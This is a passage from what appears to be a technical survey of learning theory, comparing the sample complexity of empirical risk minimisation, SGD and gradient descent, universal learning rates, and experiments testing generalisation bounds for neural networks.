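Regularised ERM reaches the same order by minimising Lₙ(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖². Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, in *Stochastic Convex Optimization*, prove this using stability. Suppose that replacing one training example moves the minimiser by a distance u. The replacement can change the comparison between the old and new minimisers by at most 2u/n, while the penalty makes the objective rise by at least λu²/2 at distance u from its minimum. Hence u ≤ 4/(λn), the expected generalisation gap is at most 4/(λn), and the expected excess risk is at most

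λ/2 + 4/(λn).

At λ = √(8/n), this is about 2.8/√n. Restricting w to a smaller ball cannot replace the penalty, because the right radius depends on the unknown distribution.

### Three sample complexities

Covering the unit ball to accuracy ε with about (3/ε)^p vectors and applying the union bound gives uniform convergence with p/ε² samples, up to logarithms. *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, 2016) showed that uniform convergence requires this order of samples, and that some minimisers need order p/ε. It left open whether ERM might also need p/ε². *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff, 2023) proved that p/ε + 1/ε² samples are enough for every minimiser, again up to logarithms.

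The table gives these orders for p = 10,000, without constants or logarithms.

| | Order | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass SGD, regularised ERM | 1/ε² | 100 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Worst minimiser | p/ε + 1/ε² | about 100,000 | about 1 million | 200 million |
| Uniform convergence | p/ε² | 1 million | 100 million | 1 trillion |

The first two rows differ by a factor of about a thousand at ε = 0.1 but only by a factor of two at ε = 1/p = 0.0001. ERM's disadvantage is therefore largest when the target accuracy is coarse and there are many parameters.

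The proved gap is smaller once the hidden constants are included. By Feldman's theorem, ERM can fail for any n up to p/(32ε). In the first column, that is 3,125 samples, while 100 suffice for one-pass SGD.

### Directions that the sample misses

In an early example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, an independent fair coin toss switches each coordinate on or off in each training example, and the loss is the length of the part of w that is switched on. The zero vector is optimal, with a loss of 0. A given coordinate is off in all n examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so among 2ⁿ coordinates, at least one is off in all n examples with probability about 63%. The unit vector along that coordinate has a training loss of 0 and a true risk of 1/2. But the number of coordinates, p, must be exponential in n, so making ERM overfit this way on 20 samples takes about a million parameters.

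Feldman uses many more directions than there are coordinates. In p dimensions, one can choose at least e^(p/8) unit vectors so that the inner product of any two is at most 1/2. Each example selects a random subset V of these vectors, including each with probability 1/2, and its loss is

the larger of 1/2 and the largest value of ⟨v, w⟩ over v in V.

At the origin the loss is always 1/2, its minimum. At any chosen vector v, the loss is 1 if V contains v and 1/2 otherwise, because the inner products with the other vectors are too small to raise the loss above 1/2. The true risk of v is therefore 3/4. If n is at most p/6, with probability above 1/2, some v appears in none of the n subsets. This v has the lowest possible training loss, so ERM may return it, with an excess risk of 1/4.

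Changing the inclusion probability to 2ε gives each vector an excess risk of ε. Each vector is then missing from all n subsets with probability about e^(−2εn). There are e^(p/8) vectors, so at least one is likely to be missing from every subset, and the minimiser can have an excess risk of ε, until n is of order p/ε.

Uniform convergence still fails at larger sample sizes because its failure does not require an unseen vector. Under the original probability of 1/2, some vector appears in noticeably fewer than half of the subsets, and its training loss is below its true risk by order √(p/n). This gap shrinks to ε only at order p/ε² samples. The vector's training loss is then close to 3/4, and ERM will not return it because the origin has a training loss of 1/2.

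The failure does not depend on the sharp corners or the complexity of these functions. Feldman proves a similar result for smooth losses, with an excess risk of 1/128. He also builds a version with at most p/2 different loss functions, each computable in time proportional to p.

### When every minimiser fails

In Feldman's construction, the origin also minimises the training loss and has zero excess risk, so an algorithm that starts there need not move. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already found a problem whose unique minimiser overfits, by adding a small strictly convex term to the loss in their example. But *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)* (Amir, Koren and Livni, 2021) points out that a learner overfits on this problem only if its training loss is exponentially close to the minimum, and that the problem's dimension is also exponential in n.

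Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, removed both limitations. For every n, they construct a problem with p = 6n parameters. With probability at least one half, every vector whose training loss is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum has excess risk above a fixed constant. This includes the exact minimiser, which is unique.

The construction starts from Feldman's version with few loss functions, which has 2n equally likely examples. An error-correcting code maps each list of 2n plus and minus signs to a direction, so that even lists that differ in one sign give clearly different directions. Example i penalises a direction only if the i-th sign in its list is plus. For any sample of n examples, the list with a minus for each sampled example and a plus for every other gives a direction that no sampled example penalises, but that at least half of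 all possible examples do.

The remaining task is to make ERM prefer this bad direction to the origin. Fixing a preference in advance cannot work, because the bad direction depends on the sample. Burla and Livni therefore add 2n further coordinates and three terms to the loss:

- A linear term moves the new coordinates towards a pattern that marks which examples are in the sample. Over the whole distribution, this term averages to zero.
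- A link term takes the largest value, over all lists of signs, of how well the list matches that pattern minus a small multiple of w's component along the list's direction. The best match is the sample's own list, so the training loss falls when w moves in the bad direction. The term is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions.
- Small quadratic terms make the minimiser unique.

The quadratic terms also explain the tolerance n^(−3/2). They make the training loss curve upwards at a rate λ of order n^(−3/2), so any vector whose training loss is within τ of the minimum lies within √(2τ/λ) of the minimiser. If τ is a small enough multiple of λ, this distance is small, and by the Lipschitz condition the vector's true risk is nearly as high as the minimiser's.

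With 10,000 samples and 60,000 parameters, n^(−3/2) is 0.000001. Regularised ERM still succeeds because its solution is much further from the minimum, at a distance of order 1/√n = 0.01. It is an open question whether there is a problem on which all approximate minimisers between these two levels fail.

When the loss is rescaled to be 1-Lipschitz, the constant excess risk in the proof is below 0.006. The 1/√n guarantee for one-pass SGD drops below 0.006 only after about 28,000 samples, so the theorem proves a separation for large problems but does not show that the minimiser is much worse than SGD on small ones.

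### Gradient descent

Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient of the whole training loss at every step. After T steps of size η, its training loss is within order η + 1/(ηT) of the minimum. Amir and colleagues quote an upper bound on its expected excess risk of order

η√T + 1/(ηT) + ηT/n.

The first term comes from instability. When the loss has corners, a tiny change in the data can send each step in a new direction, and T perpendicular steps of size η cover a distance η√T. Amir and colleagues proved that this term is unavoidable, though only in exponential dimension. Gradient descent then needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps to reach an excess risk of ε. At ε = 0.1 with 100 samples, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 steps and a million gradient evaluations, compared with 100 evaluations for one-pass SGD.

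Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, lowered the dimension in which gradient descent is known to overfit to order n. With the common step size 1/√T, and the number of steps T up to order n^1.5, the excess risk in dimension p can be of order p/n + 1/√n, which is no better than that of the worst minimiser.

These lower bounds left open whether training for a very long time with very small steps, which keeps η√T small, would work. Burla and Livni proved that it can fail too. For p = 6n and ηT above √n, the excess risk can be of order √(ηT/n^1.5), up to a constant, however small the steps are. The table shows the order of the excess risk for n = 10,000 when η√T is negligible.

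| ηT | Training loss above its minimum | Excess risk, lower bound | Excess risk, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1 | 100 (vacuous) |

Longer training lowers the training loss in every row but raises the worst-case excess risk. The bounds at ηT = 10,000 differ by a factor of ten, so the point where overfitting sets in is still quite uncertain.

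The guarantee for SGD no longer holds once it reuses data, because the third step of the proof requires each example to be new. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni prove in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) that, with step size 1/√n and p proportional to n, a second pass over the same examples can raise the excess risk from order 1/√n to a constant. *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) constructs problems on which one-pass SGD reaches low true risk while its training loss stays a constant amount above the minimum, with a generalisation gap of the same order. A bound on that gap therefore cannot explain why one-pass SGD learns.

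### How much the worst cases prove

Researchers designed these problems to make ERM fail. Burla and Livni's link term, for instance, is a maximum over 2^(2n) lists of signs, unlike any loss in ordinary use. They accept that their theorem shows only that such a problem exists. But they argue that one-pass SGD, regularised ERM and gradient descent with suitable settings succeed on every convex problem, including this one, so they must succeed for some reason other than that minimisers of convex training losses usually generalise.

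A single counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all convex problems, but it doesn't show how often ERM fails on the problems people actually solve. ERM cannot fail in this way on a large family of problems, those where the loss depends on w only through a linear prediction ⟨w, x⟩, as in logistic regression and support vector machines. For predictors of bounded norm, the Rademacher calculation limits the uniform deviation to order 1/√n in any dimension, so every minimiser comes within ε of the lowest possible risk after order 1/ε² samples. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that convex problems from supervised learning are usually of this kind, because the usual losses are convex in w for both positive and negative labels only if the prediction is both convex and concave in w, and hence linear.

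According to *Thinking Outside the Ball* (Amir, Livni and Srebro, 2022), gradient descent with early stopping needs only about 1/ε² samples and 1/ε² steps on these problems, even without a penalty or a projection. Neither result covers neural networks, because their training loss is not convex in the weights.

In the finite-dimensional constructions, the hard problem also changes with the sample size n. Burla and Livni's construction, for example, has 6n parameters and 2n possible examples. If the number of parameters p stays fixed as n grows, the bound of Carmon and colleagues implies that the excess risk of every minimiser tends to zero at a rate of order p/n + 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

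## Rates for one fixed data distribution

Many of the lower bounds above use a different hard problem for each sample size n, such as a coin whose bias shrinks like 1/√n. Worst-case bounds must allow for this because they cover the worst distribution at each n. Someone who collects more data from a fixed distribution moves along its learning curve, which plots expected loss or excess risk against n. A worst-case bound limits only the upper envelope of these curves, the highest value any of them takes at each n.

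Haussler points out in *Overview of the Probably Approximately Correct (PAC) Learning Framework* that no experiment can observe the envelope, because an experiment follows one distribution. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) write in *A Theory of Universal Learning* that measuring it would require repeating the experiment for many distributions and keeping only the worst error at each sample size.

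### Exponential curves under a 1/√n envelope

An example is a class of two classifiers, one that always answers "plus" and one that always answers "minus". For every input, the label is "plus" with probability 1/2 + γ/2, so the true risk of the first classifier is lower by γ. ERM picks the second if most of the sampled labels are "minus", and its excess risk is then γ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most e^(−nγ²/2), so the expected excess risk falls exponentially with n for any fixed γ. The table gives the expected excess risk for three values of γ, and for the γ that maximises it at each n, when ties are broken at random with equal probability.

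| Samples | Lead 0.2 | Lead 0.05 | Lead 0.01 | Worst lead at this n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0044 | 0.015 | 0.0046 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0028 | 0.0038 | 0.0054 |
| 10,000 | below 10⁻⁸⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0016 | 0.0017 |

The last column is the envelope, which is about 0.17/√n, so halving it takes four times the data. No single distribution matches the envelope at every n, because the lead that gives the largest excess risk shrinks as about 0.75/√n, from 0.075 at 100 samples to 0.0075 at 10,000. When the lead is much larger than this, ERM usually picks the better hypothesis. When it is much smaller, picking the worse one adds little excess risk.

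The same argument covers any finite class. Let γ be the difference in true risk between the best classifier and the next best. ERM can pick a worse classifier only if some training loss is at least γ/2 away from its true risk, so by the union bound the expected excess risk is at most

2M e^(−γ²n/2),

as Hanneke and Moran (2026) show in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*. The worst-case bound of order √(ln M/n) is also correct. It holds for every γ at once, and for any n one can choose a γ so small that the exponential has not yet begun to fall.

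With squared loss, this changes how ERM compares with methods that combine predictors. In the earlier example with a million predictors, one matches the target 52% of the time and the rest guess at random, and at 10,000 samples ERM usually picks one of the random guessers. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel, 2026) bounds the probability that ERM misses the best predictor by M e^(−γ²n/8). With γ = 0.02, this bound exceeds 1 up to about 276,000 samples, but at a million samples it is 2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

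The sequential averaging method that outperformed ERM in the worst case does not reach an exponential rate. Its output always gives weight 1/(n + 1) to the initial unweighted average of all the predictors, so its excess risk can stay at order 1/n² even when one predictor is perfect. Q-aggregation combines predictors using a penalty that accounts for how much they disagree. Høgsgaard and colleagues prove that for finite classes it has both the best worst-case rate, ln M/n, and an exponential rate on each distribution. They also prove that for some countably infinite classes, no algorithm can match the best guarantees of both types.

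### Universal rates

Bousquet and colleagues define a rate that follows each distribution separately. A class is universally learnable at rate R if some learner satisfies, for every distribution under consideration,

expected excess risk ≤ C · R(cn) for all n,

where the positive constants C and c may depend on the distribution. A uniform, or worst-case, rate requires the same C and c for all distributions. For the finite class above, R(n) = e^(−n), C = 2M and c = γ²/2. The constant c matters mainly for exponential rates, because for R(n) = 1/n one can absorb it into C.

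*Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Hanneke and Xu, 2024) applies this definition to ERM in the realisable setting. The bound must hold for every ERM algorithm, so the rates describe the worst way of choosing among minimisers. Hanneke and Xu call a rate exact if, in addition, there is one fixed distribution on which some ERM algorithm has an expected error of at least C · R(cn) for infinitely many n. They also use "realisable" slightly more broadly than before, requiring the class to contain classifiers with arbitrarily small true risk but not necessarily one with zero risk.

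### Four rates in the realisable setting

Hanneke and Xu prove that, for a class with at least three members, the exact universal rate of ERM is always one of four.

**Finite classes have rate e^(−n).** Let γ be the smallest positive error of any classifier in the class. If the class contains a perfect predictor, the earlier union bound gives an expected ERM error of at most M(1 − γ)ⁿ.

**Infinite classes have rate 1/n unless they contain a structure described below.** The standard example is the class of thresholds on the positive integers, which label every integer from some t upwards "plus". If the correct threshold is 20, and the integers 19 and 20 each have probability 0.01, ERM makes no errors once the sample contains both. The probability that either is missing falls exponentially with sample size, and is below 0.0001 for 1,000 examples.

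The slower rate appears when every label is "minus" and the integer t has probability 2^(−t). Every threshold has some error, but moving it far enough out makes the error as small as one likes. The worst minimiser switches to "plus" just after the largest sampled integer, so it errs on a fresh example only if that example is larger than all n sampled ones. Each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the largest, so this happens with probability at most 1/(n + 1), or about 0.72/n after allowing for ties. Every infinite class has some distribution on which the worst minimiser's error falls this slowly.

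**Infinite classes of finite VC dimension that contain the structure have rate log(n)/n.** The standard example is the class of single-point indicators, each of which equals 1 on exactly one integer and 0 elsewhere. The coupon collector's argument from the section on lower bounds gives the logarithm using a different distribution for each n, but one fixed distribution can also produce it. This distribution divides the integers into blocks of 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, squaring the size each time, and gives the blocks total probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. All labels are 0.

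Each point of the third block has probability 1/2,048. After 11,357 examples, the sample still misses at least one of them with probability about 63%, and a minimiser that predicts 1 on one missed point has an error of 0.0005, a little over half of ln(n)/n. At 50,000 examples, the sample has almost certainly covered the third block, and the error is about one in a million until the sample covers the fourth block, near 11.6 million examples. At that size, the error is again more than half of ln(n)/n. The ln(n)/n rate is exact because the error returns to that order at infinitely many n, although it is far lower at most sample sizes in between.

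Whether a class has an infinite star-eluder sequence separates the 1/n rate from the log(n)/n rate. A star set is a set of points with a reference labelling such that, for each point, some classifier disagrees with the reference only at that point. A star-eluder sequence consists of blocks of 1, 2, 3, … points, all with the same reference, where each block is a star set for the classifiers that agree with the reference on all earlier blocks. Single-point indicators have an infinite sequence of this kind, with 0 everywhere as the reference. Thresholds do not, because a threshold that labels one point "plus" must also label every larger point "plus".

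A class can have arbitrarily large star sets and still have a universal rate of 1/n under ERM. Hanneke and Xu construct such a class, in which a single label of 0 rules out every classifier built around a later block. Its worst-case rate under ERM includes the logarithm.

Classes of infinite VC dimension have arbitrarily slow rates. This means that for any function R that tends to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution on which some ERM algorithm has error above R(n) for infinitely many n. In Hanneke and Xu's example, the inputs are grouped into blocks of 2, 4, 8, … points, and each classifier outputs 1 on at least half of one block and 0 elsewhere. The correct label is always 0. If a block has 2³⁰ points and a total probability of 0.01, a sample of 50 billion examples misses more than half of its points. A minimiser that outputs 1 on the missed points has an error of at least 0.005.

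ERM may also fail to converge. For example, inputs may be uniform between 0 and 1, and the class may consist of the earlier classifiers that output "plus" only on a finite set of points, together with the correct classifier, which outputs "plus" everywhere. ERM can then choose the classifier that outputs "plus" only on the sampled points, which has zero training loss but a true risk of 1 at every n.

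### Three rates with noisy labels

Hanneke and Xu (2025) prove in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* that only three rates remain in the agnostic setting. Finite classes again have rate e^(−n), and classes of infinite VC dimension again have arbitrarily slow rates. Every infinite class of finite VC dimension has a rate of o(n^(−1/2)), meaning that on each distribution the excess risk divided by n^(−1/2) tends to zero. Thresholds and single-point indicators both fall in this last group, so they no longer have different rates.

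The upper bound uses localisation, which shows that the excess risk of ERM is at most of order √(q/n), where q is the probability that the chosen classifier disagrees with a best one. On a fixed distribution, q tends to zero as n grows, so the excess risk falls faster than n^(−1/2). The improvement depends on the distribution and can be as small as a factor of 1/ln ln n.

The proof of the lower bound uses inputs x₁, x₂, … from a sequence like the all-minus sequence for thresholds. Input xᵢ has probability pᵢ, and its more probable label has probability 1/2 + εᵢ. With n = 1/(8εᵢ²) samples, the labels at xᵢ are too noisy to identify the more probable one reliably. If no later input appears in the sample, ERM picks the wrong label at xᵢ or at an earlier input with probability at least 1/10. This mistake adds at least 2pᵢεᵢ to the excess risk, which is of order pᵢ/√n. The pᵢ must tend to zero,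 but if εᵢ shrinks fast enough, pᵢ falls arbitrarily slowly as a function of n.

ERM can converge faster on a particular distribution than the rate for its hypothesis class. Hanneke and Xu show that this depends on the Bayes-optimal classifier, which gives every input its more probable label. For example, when ERM learns thresholds on the integers with 10% label noise, its rate is still exponential if the Bayes-optimal classifier switches labels at 20. The rate is slower only if the Bayes-optimal classifier labels all the integers "minus", apart from inputs of probability zero.

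For comparison, the worst-case agnostic sample complexity is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε². The related-work section of Hanneke and Xu's agnostic paper mistakenly has n in place of ε² in this formula, but the paper's comparison of rates correctly lists the uniform rate as n^(−1/2).

### When another learner has a faster curve

ERM's slow rates often come from a poor choice among minimisers. On the all-minus distribution with probabilities 2^(−t), a minimiser that switches to "plus" n places beyond the largest sampled integer has an error of at most 2^(−n). An improper learner that answers "minus" everywhere until it sees a "plus", and then switches at the smallest integer labelled "plus", has an exponential rate on every realisable distribution.

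This does not work for thresholds on the real line, because after any sequence of labels there are still points between the largest known "minus" and the smallest known "plus" whose label is undetermined. On the integers, one "plus" leaves finitely many candidate thresholds. Bousquet and colleagues describe this difference using the Littlestone tree, a binary tree of questions about labels in which every path of answers fits some classifier in the class. If no such tree is infinite, the best learner's rate in the realisable case is e^(−n). Schuurmans (1997), in *Characterizing Rational Versus Exponential Learning Curves*, had already found this dividing line for nested classes such as thresholds.

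Hanneke and Moran prove that, in the agnostic setting, the best rate for a class with no infinite Littlestone tree is nearly exponential unless the class is finite. For an infinite class of this kind, some learner attains e^(−n/ln n), for instance, but no learner attains an exponential rate on every distribution.

| Class | ERM, realisable | Best learner, realisable | ERM, agnostic | Best learner, agnostic |
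|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | e^(−n) | e^(−n) | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
| Thresholds on the integers | 1/n | e^(−n) | o(n^(−1/2)) | nearly e^(−n) |
| Single-point indicators | log(n)/n | e^(−n) | o(n^(−1/2)) | nearly e^(−n) |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1/n | 1/n | o(n^(−1/2)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| At least half of one block | arbitrarily slow | e^(−n) | arbitrarily slow | nearly e^(−n) |

### Unknown constants

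A universal rate describes how excess risk eventually falls as n grows, but it gives no guarantee at a given n, because C and c depend on the unknown distribution. For example, an excess risk that stays at 0.3 for the first billion samples and then falls exponentially still has an exponential rate. With a million classifiers and 20,000 samples, the bound 2M e^(−γ²n/2) is 0.00003 if the lead γ is 0.05, but vacuous if γ is 0.005. In the table for two classifiers, the curve for a lead of 0.01 is exponential but nearly flat between 100 and 1,000 samples.

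Hanneke and Xu remove part of this uncertainty for the realisable setting. They prove that the expected error of ERM is at most

28 d′ log₂(n)/n + 2^(−⌊n/(2κ)⌋),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and κ depends on the distribution. The VC-eluder dimension d′ is the largest block size for which there is an endless sequence of blocks, each of which the classifiers that fit all earlier blocks can label in every way. It can be much smaller than the VC dimension. Suppose a class labels 1,000 special points freely and also answers 1 on exactly one integer. Its VC dimension is 1,001, but d′ is 1, because a long enough sample settles the labels of all special points that have positive probability. If some of these points are very rare, this takes a very long sample, and the bound is vacuous whenever n is below 2κ. Nobody can calculate κ without knowing the distribution.

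For a finite class, a uniform deviation bound can sometimes show from the sample alone that ERM has found the best classifier. With a million classifiers and 20,000 samples, every training loss is within 0.021 of its true risk with probability at least 95%. If the lowest training loss is more than 0.042 below the next lowest, the classifier with the lowest loss is the best in the class at this confidence level. With a smaller gap, ERM may well have picked the best classifier, but this bound cannot confirm it.

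## Experiments on how bounds for neural networks change with data

Researchers can compute certain bounds on a trained network's error and compare them with its test error, whereas they cannot compute the constants in a universal rate. Repeating the comparison at several training-set sizes n shows whether the bound and the error shrink at the same speed. A bound that is ten times too large but falls at the right speed still indicates how much more data would halve the error. If the bound falls too slowly, solving it for the n needed to reach a target error gives a value that is far too large, and if it rises with n, there may be no solution.

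### Real and random labels

An experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed why bounds for a whole class are not very informative for large networks. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), they trained several networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories, then trained the same networks on the same images with every label replaced by a random one. The table gives their results without data augmentation or weight decay, two common techniques against overfitting.

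| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

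All four networks also fitted the real labels perfectly. Fitting random labels required no change in the training settings and increased training time by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels.

Images with randomly assigned labels are a valid data distribution, and the generalisation gap on it is about 0.9. A bound that depends only on the hypothesis class and the images has the same value for real and random labels, so it must be at least about 0.9 for both. Inception's actual gap on the real labels was 0.14. In the corresponding binary classification problem, a hypothesis class that can fit random labels makes the Rademacher bound vacuous. The same argument applies to stability bounds that use the largest change in loss over all training sets, because that maximum includes training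 sets with the worst possible labels.

With weight decay, which penalises large weights, Inception still fitted the random CIFAR-10 labels, although AlexNet did not. Memorising the labels also takes far fewer parameters than these networks have. Zhang and colleagues construct a two-layer network with 2n + k parameters that fits any labels on n distinct inputs with k coordinates. It projects the inputs onto a line, places one unit's threshold just below each projected point, and solves for the n output weights one after another. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 coordinates per image, 103,072 parameters are enough.

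These experiments cover particular sample sizes. A fixed network can memorise only a limited number of random labels, so a class-wide bound must eventually become informative, but only at sample sizes well beyond that limit.

### Norm-based bounds that rise with n

After this result, researchers looked for bounds that depend on the trained weights. For linear predictors, the length limits B and R gave a Rademacher complexity of BR/√n in any dimension, and norm-based bounds extend this idea to networks. Let γ be a margin, meaning the amount by which the network's score for the correct label must exceed its score for every other label. With high probability, the true error is then at most the fraction of training examples with a margin below γ, plus a term of order

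(R ℓ √h / (γ √n)) × (s₁ s₂ … s_ℓ) × dist,

for a network with ℓ layers of width h. Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the spectral norms of the weight matrices, where a spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The last factor, dist, measures how far training moved the weights from their random starting values, relative to the spectral norms.

The formula contains 1/√n, but the norms of the trained network can also depend on n. Nagarajan and Kolter measured this dependence in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using SGD with a batch size of 1. To make different sample sizes comparable, they stopped each run when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10.

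The test error fell as n^(−0.43). Over the same range, the distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to n. Therefore, the bound above, by Neyshabur and colleagues, and a similar one by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With ten times the data, the test error falls to 37% of its former value, while the bounds become at least 4.8 times as large.

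The result depends strongly on how the network is trained. The table shows three of the settings.

| Setting | Test error | Norm-based bounds | Data needed to halve the test error | Data needed to halve the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers, batch size 1 | n^(−0.43) | n^0.68 or faster | 5 times | the bounds rise |
| Five layers, batch size 32 | n^(−0.44) | n^(−0.23) | 5 times | 20 times |
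| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | n^(−0.35) | n^(−0.066) at best | 7 times | about 36,000 times |

Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that larger batches give smaller bounds because they add less noise to the weight updates. At a fixed 16,384 samples, small batches gave bounds about a hundred times larger than large batches did but slightly lower test error, so the bounds rank the batch sizes in the wrong order.

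A larger margin threshold γ reduces the second term of the bound but counts more training examples as errors. The median training margin grew as n^0.2. Setting γ to this median counted half of the training examples as errors, so the bound on the error rate could not be below 50%, and the bounds still grew as n^0.48. With a squared loss, the weights do not have to grow indefinitely to reach the minimum, but their distance from the starting weights still grew as n^0.35.

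Older bounds based on parameter counts have a better dependence on n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, one of them is ℓh/√n, which falls almost as fast as the test error. But its value is about 21 at MNIST's 60,000 training examples, and it drops below 1 only after 26 million. Replacing the parameter count with norms was meant to make the bound smaller, but in these experiments it worsened the dependence on n.

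In a large 2020 study by Dziugaite and colleagues, other quantities based on norms and margins did follow the test error as n changed, but they were not proven bounds. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) cites this study in its review of the evidence.

### A good classifier that fails on the flipped sample

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether better norms could fix the bounds. They proved that even the tightest possible version of uniform convergence, which covers only the predictors that the algorithm returns on typical samples, can fail for a linear classifier.

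In a simple case of their construction, each input has one signal coordinate, equal to 2/√n for one class and −2/√n for the other, and k noise coordinates, which are independent Gaussians with variance 32/k. Starting from zero, the algorithm takes one gradient step, which makes the weight vector the sum of all training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. With n = 1,000 and k = 1,000,000, multiplying the classifier's output by the correct label gives the following:

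- **On a fresh input**, the signal contributes 4. The noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32√(n/k) ≈ 1, because the fresh noise is nearly perpendicular to the noise in the training inputs. The classifier errs on about 0.004% of inputs.
- **On a training input**, the signal contributes 4 and the noise about 32, because the weights contain that input's own noise. The total is about 36, so the training loss is 0.
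- **On a training input with its noise flipped in sign**, the total is about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier errs on every one of them.

Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the flipped sample is as probable as the original. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a set of samples with total probability δ, but the set must be the same for every predictor. With δ = 0.05, a random sample and its flipped version both lie outside the excluded set with probability at least 90%. For at least one such sample, training also produces a classifier that is accurate on fresh inputs but wrong on the entire flipped sample. That classifier has a true risk of nearly 0 and a loss of 1 on the flipped sample, which is outside the excluded set, so the uniform deviation is nearly 1.

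This class contains only classifiers that the algorithm would return, and all of them have negligible true risk. A norm-based bound also fails on this problem. The weight vector has length about 6√n and the inputs have length about 5.7, so with a margin of 36 the Rademacher term is about 1.9 at every n.

The construction uses a different distribution for each n, since the signal coordinate is 2/√n. If the distribution for n = 1,000 stays fixed while n grows, the signal contributes 4n/1,000 and an input's own noise still contributes 32. Beyond 8,000 samples, the classifier labels most of the flipped sample correctly, and the argument fails.

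Nagarajan and Kolter's second example keeps the distribution fixed, but they support it by experiment instead of a full proof. The two classes lie on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, and a network with 100,000 hidden units learns to separate them. As the training-set size n grows from about 4,000 to 65,000, the network's test error falls roughly as n^(−0.5). Moving every training point to the other sphere and changing its label gives a sample with the same distribution as the original, but the network misclassifies all of it, even when trained on 60,000 points. They conjecture that SGD finds boundaries that are simple overall but have small irregularities around the training points, which have little effect on test error. They also say that their results do not rule out uniform convergence for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

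### Bounding one side only

On the flipped sample, the classifier has a high training loss and a low true risk, which is harmless to its users. A guarantee only has to rule out the opposite case, a true risk far above the training loss. Nagarajan and Kolter state that their proof does not cover such one-sided bounds. They add that existing proof techniques, including those for PAC-Bayes bounds, also control the harmless side, even though PAC-Bayes bounds are usually stated in one-sided form.

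In *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) explain why no similar counterexample to one-sided bounds can exist. Suppose the algorithm returns a predictor with true risk at most ε on all but a fraction δ of samples. If we keep only the predictors from those samples, each has true risk at most ε above its training loss on any sample, because the training loss is never negative. But this argument assumes that the algorithm succeeds, so it cannot be used to prove that it does.

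A useful one-sided bound needs a class that can be described without knowing the answer, such as all weight vectors up to a certain length. Zhou and colleagues studied such classes in a regression problem where the target is a linear function of a few signal features, plus noise of variance σ². The inputs also contain junk features, which are unrelated to the target and have a total variance of λ. The learner picks the shortest weight vector that fits every training target exactly. The junk features absorb the noise in the training targets but barely affect fresh predictions, for the same reason as in the linear classifier above. As the number of junk features goes to infinity with n fixed, the predictions approach those of ridge regression on the signal features alone, which is least squares with a penalty of λ times the squared length of the weights. If λ/n tends to zero as n grows, the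 true risk tends to σ², the lowest possible value.

The squared length of the weight vector is about σ²n/λ, which grows with n. Zhou and colleagues proved that the expected two-sided deviation over all weight vectors of at most this length tends to infinity. This happens because the sample variance of the inputs differs from the true variance in some direction by an amount of order √(λ/n), and multiplying this error by the squared length gives σ²√(n/λ). They expected the one-sided deviation to diverge as well. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland proved that it does whenever there is at least one signal feature, in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (September 2026). Ordinary norm bounds therefore fail in this problem even in the one-sided version, which avoids Nagarajan and Kolter's counterexample.

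### Predictors with zero training loss

Zhou and colleagues found that uniform convergence works if it covers only predictors that have both a small norm and zero training loss. The union bound for the realisable setting also covered only predictors with zero training loss, but here the targets are noisy, so even the best predictor has a true risk of σ².

Their proof compares the shortest exact fit, ŵ, with any other exact fit w. The difference w − ŵ is perpendicular to every training input and to ŵ itself, so its squared length is ‖w‖² − ‖ŵ‖². In directions perpendicular to the training inputs, the variance of a fresh input is at most about λ/n. If w is α times as long as ŵ, it can therefore add at most about

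(λ/n) × (α² − 1) × σ²n/λ = (α² − 1)σ²

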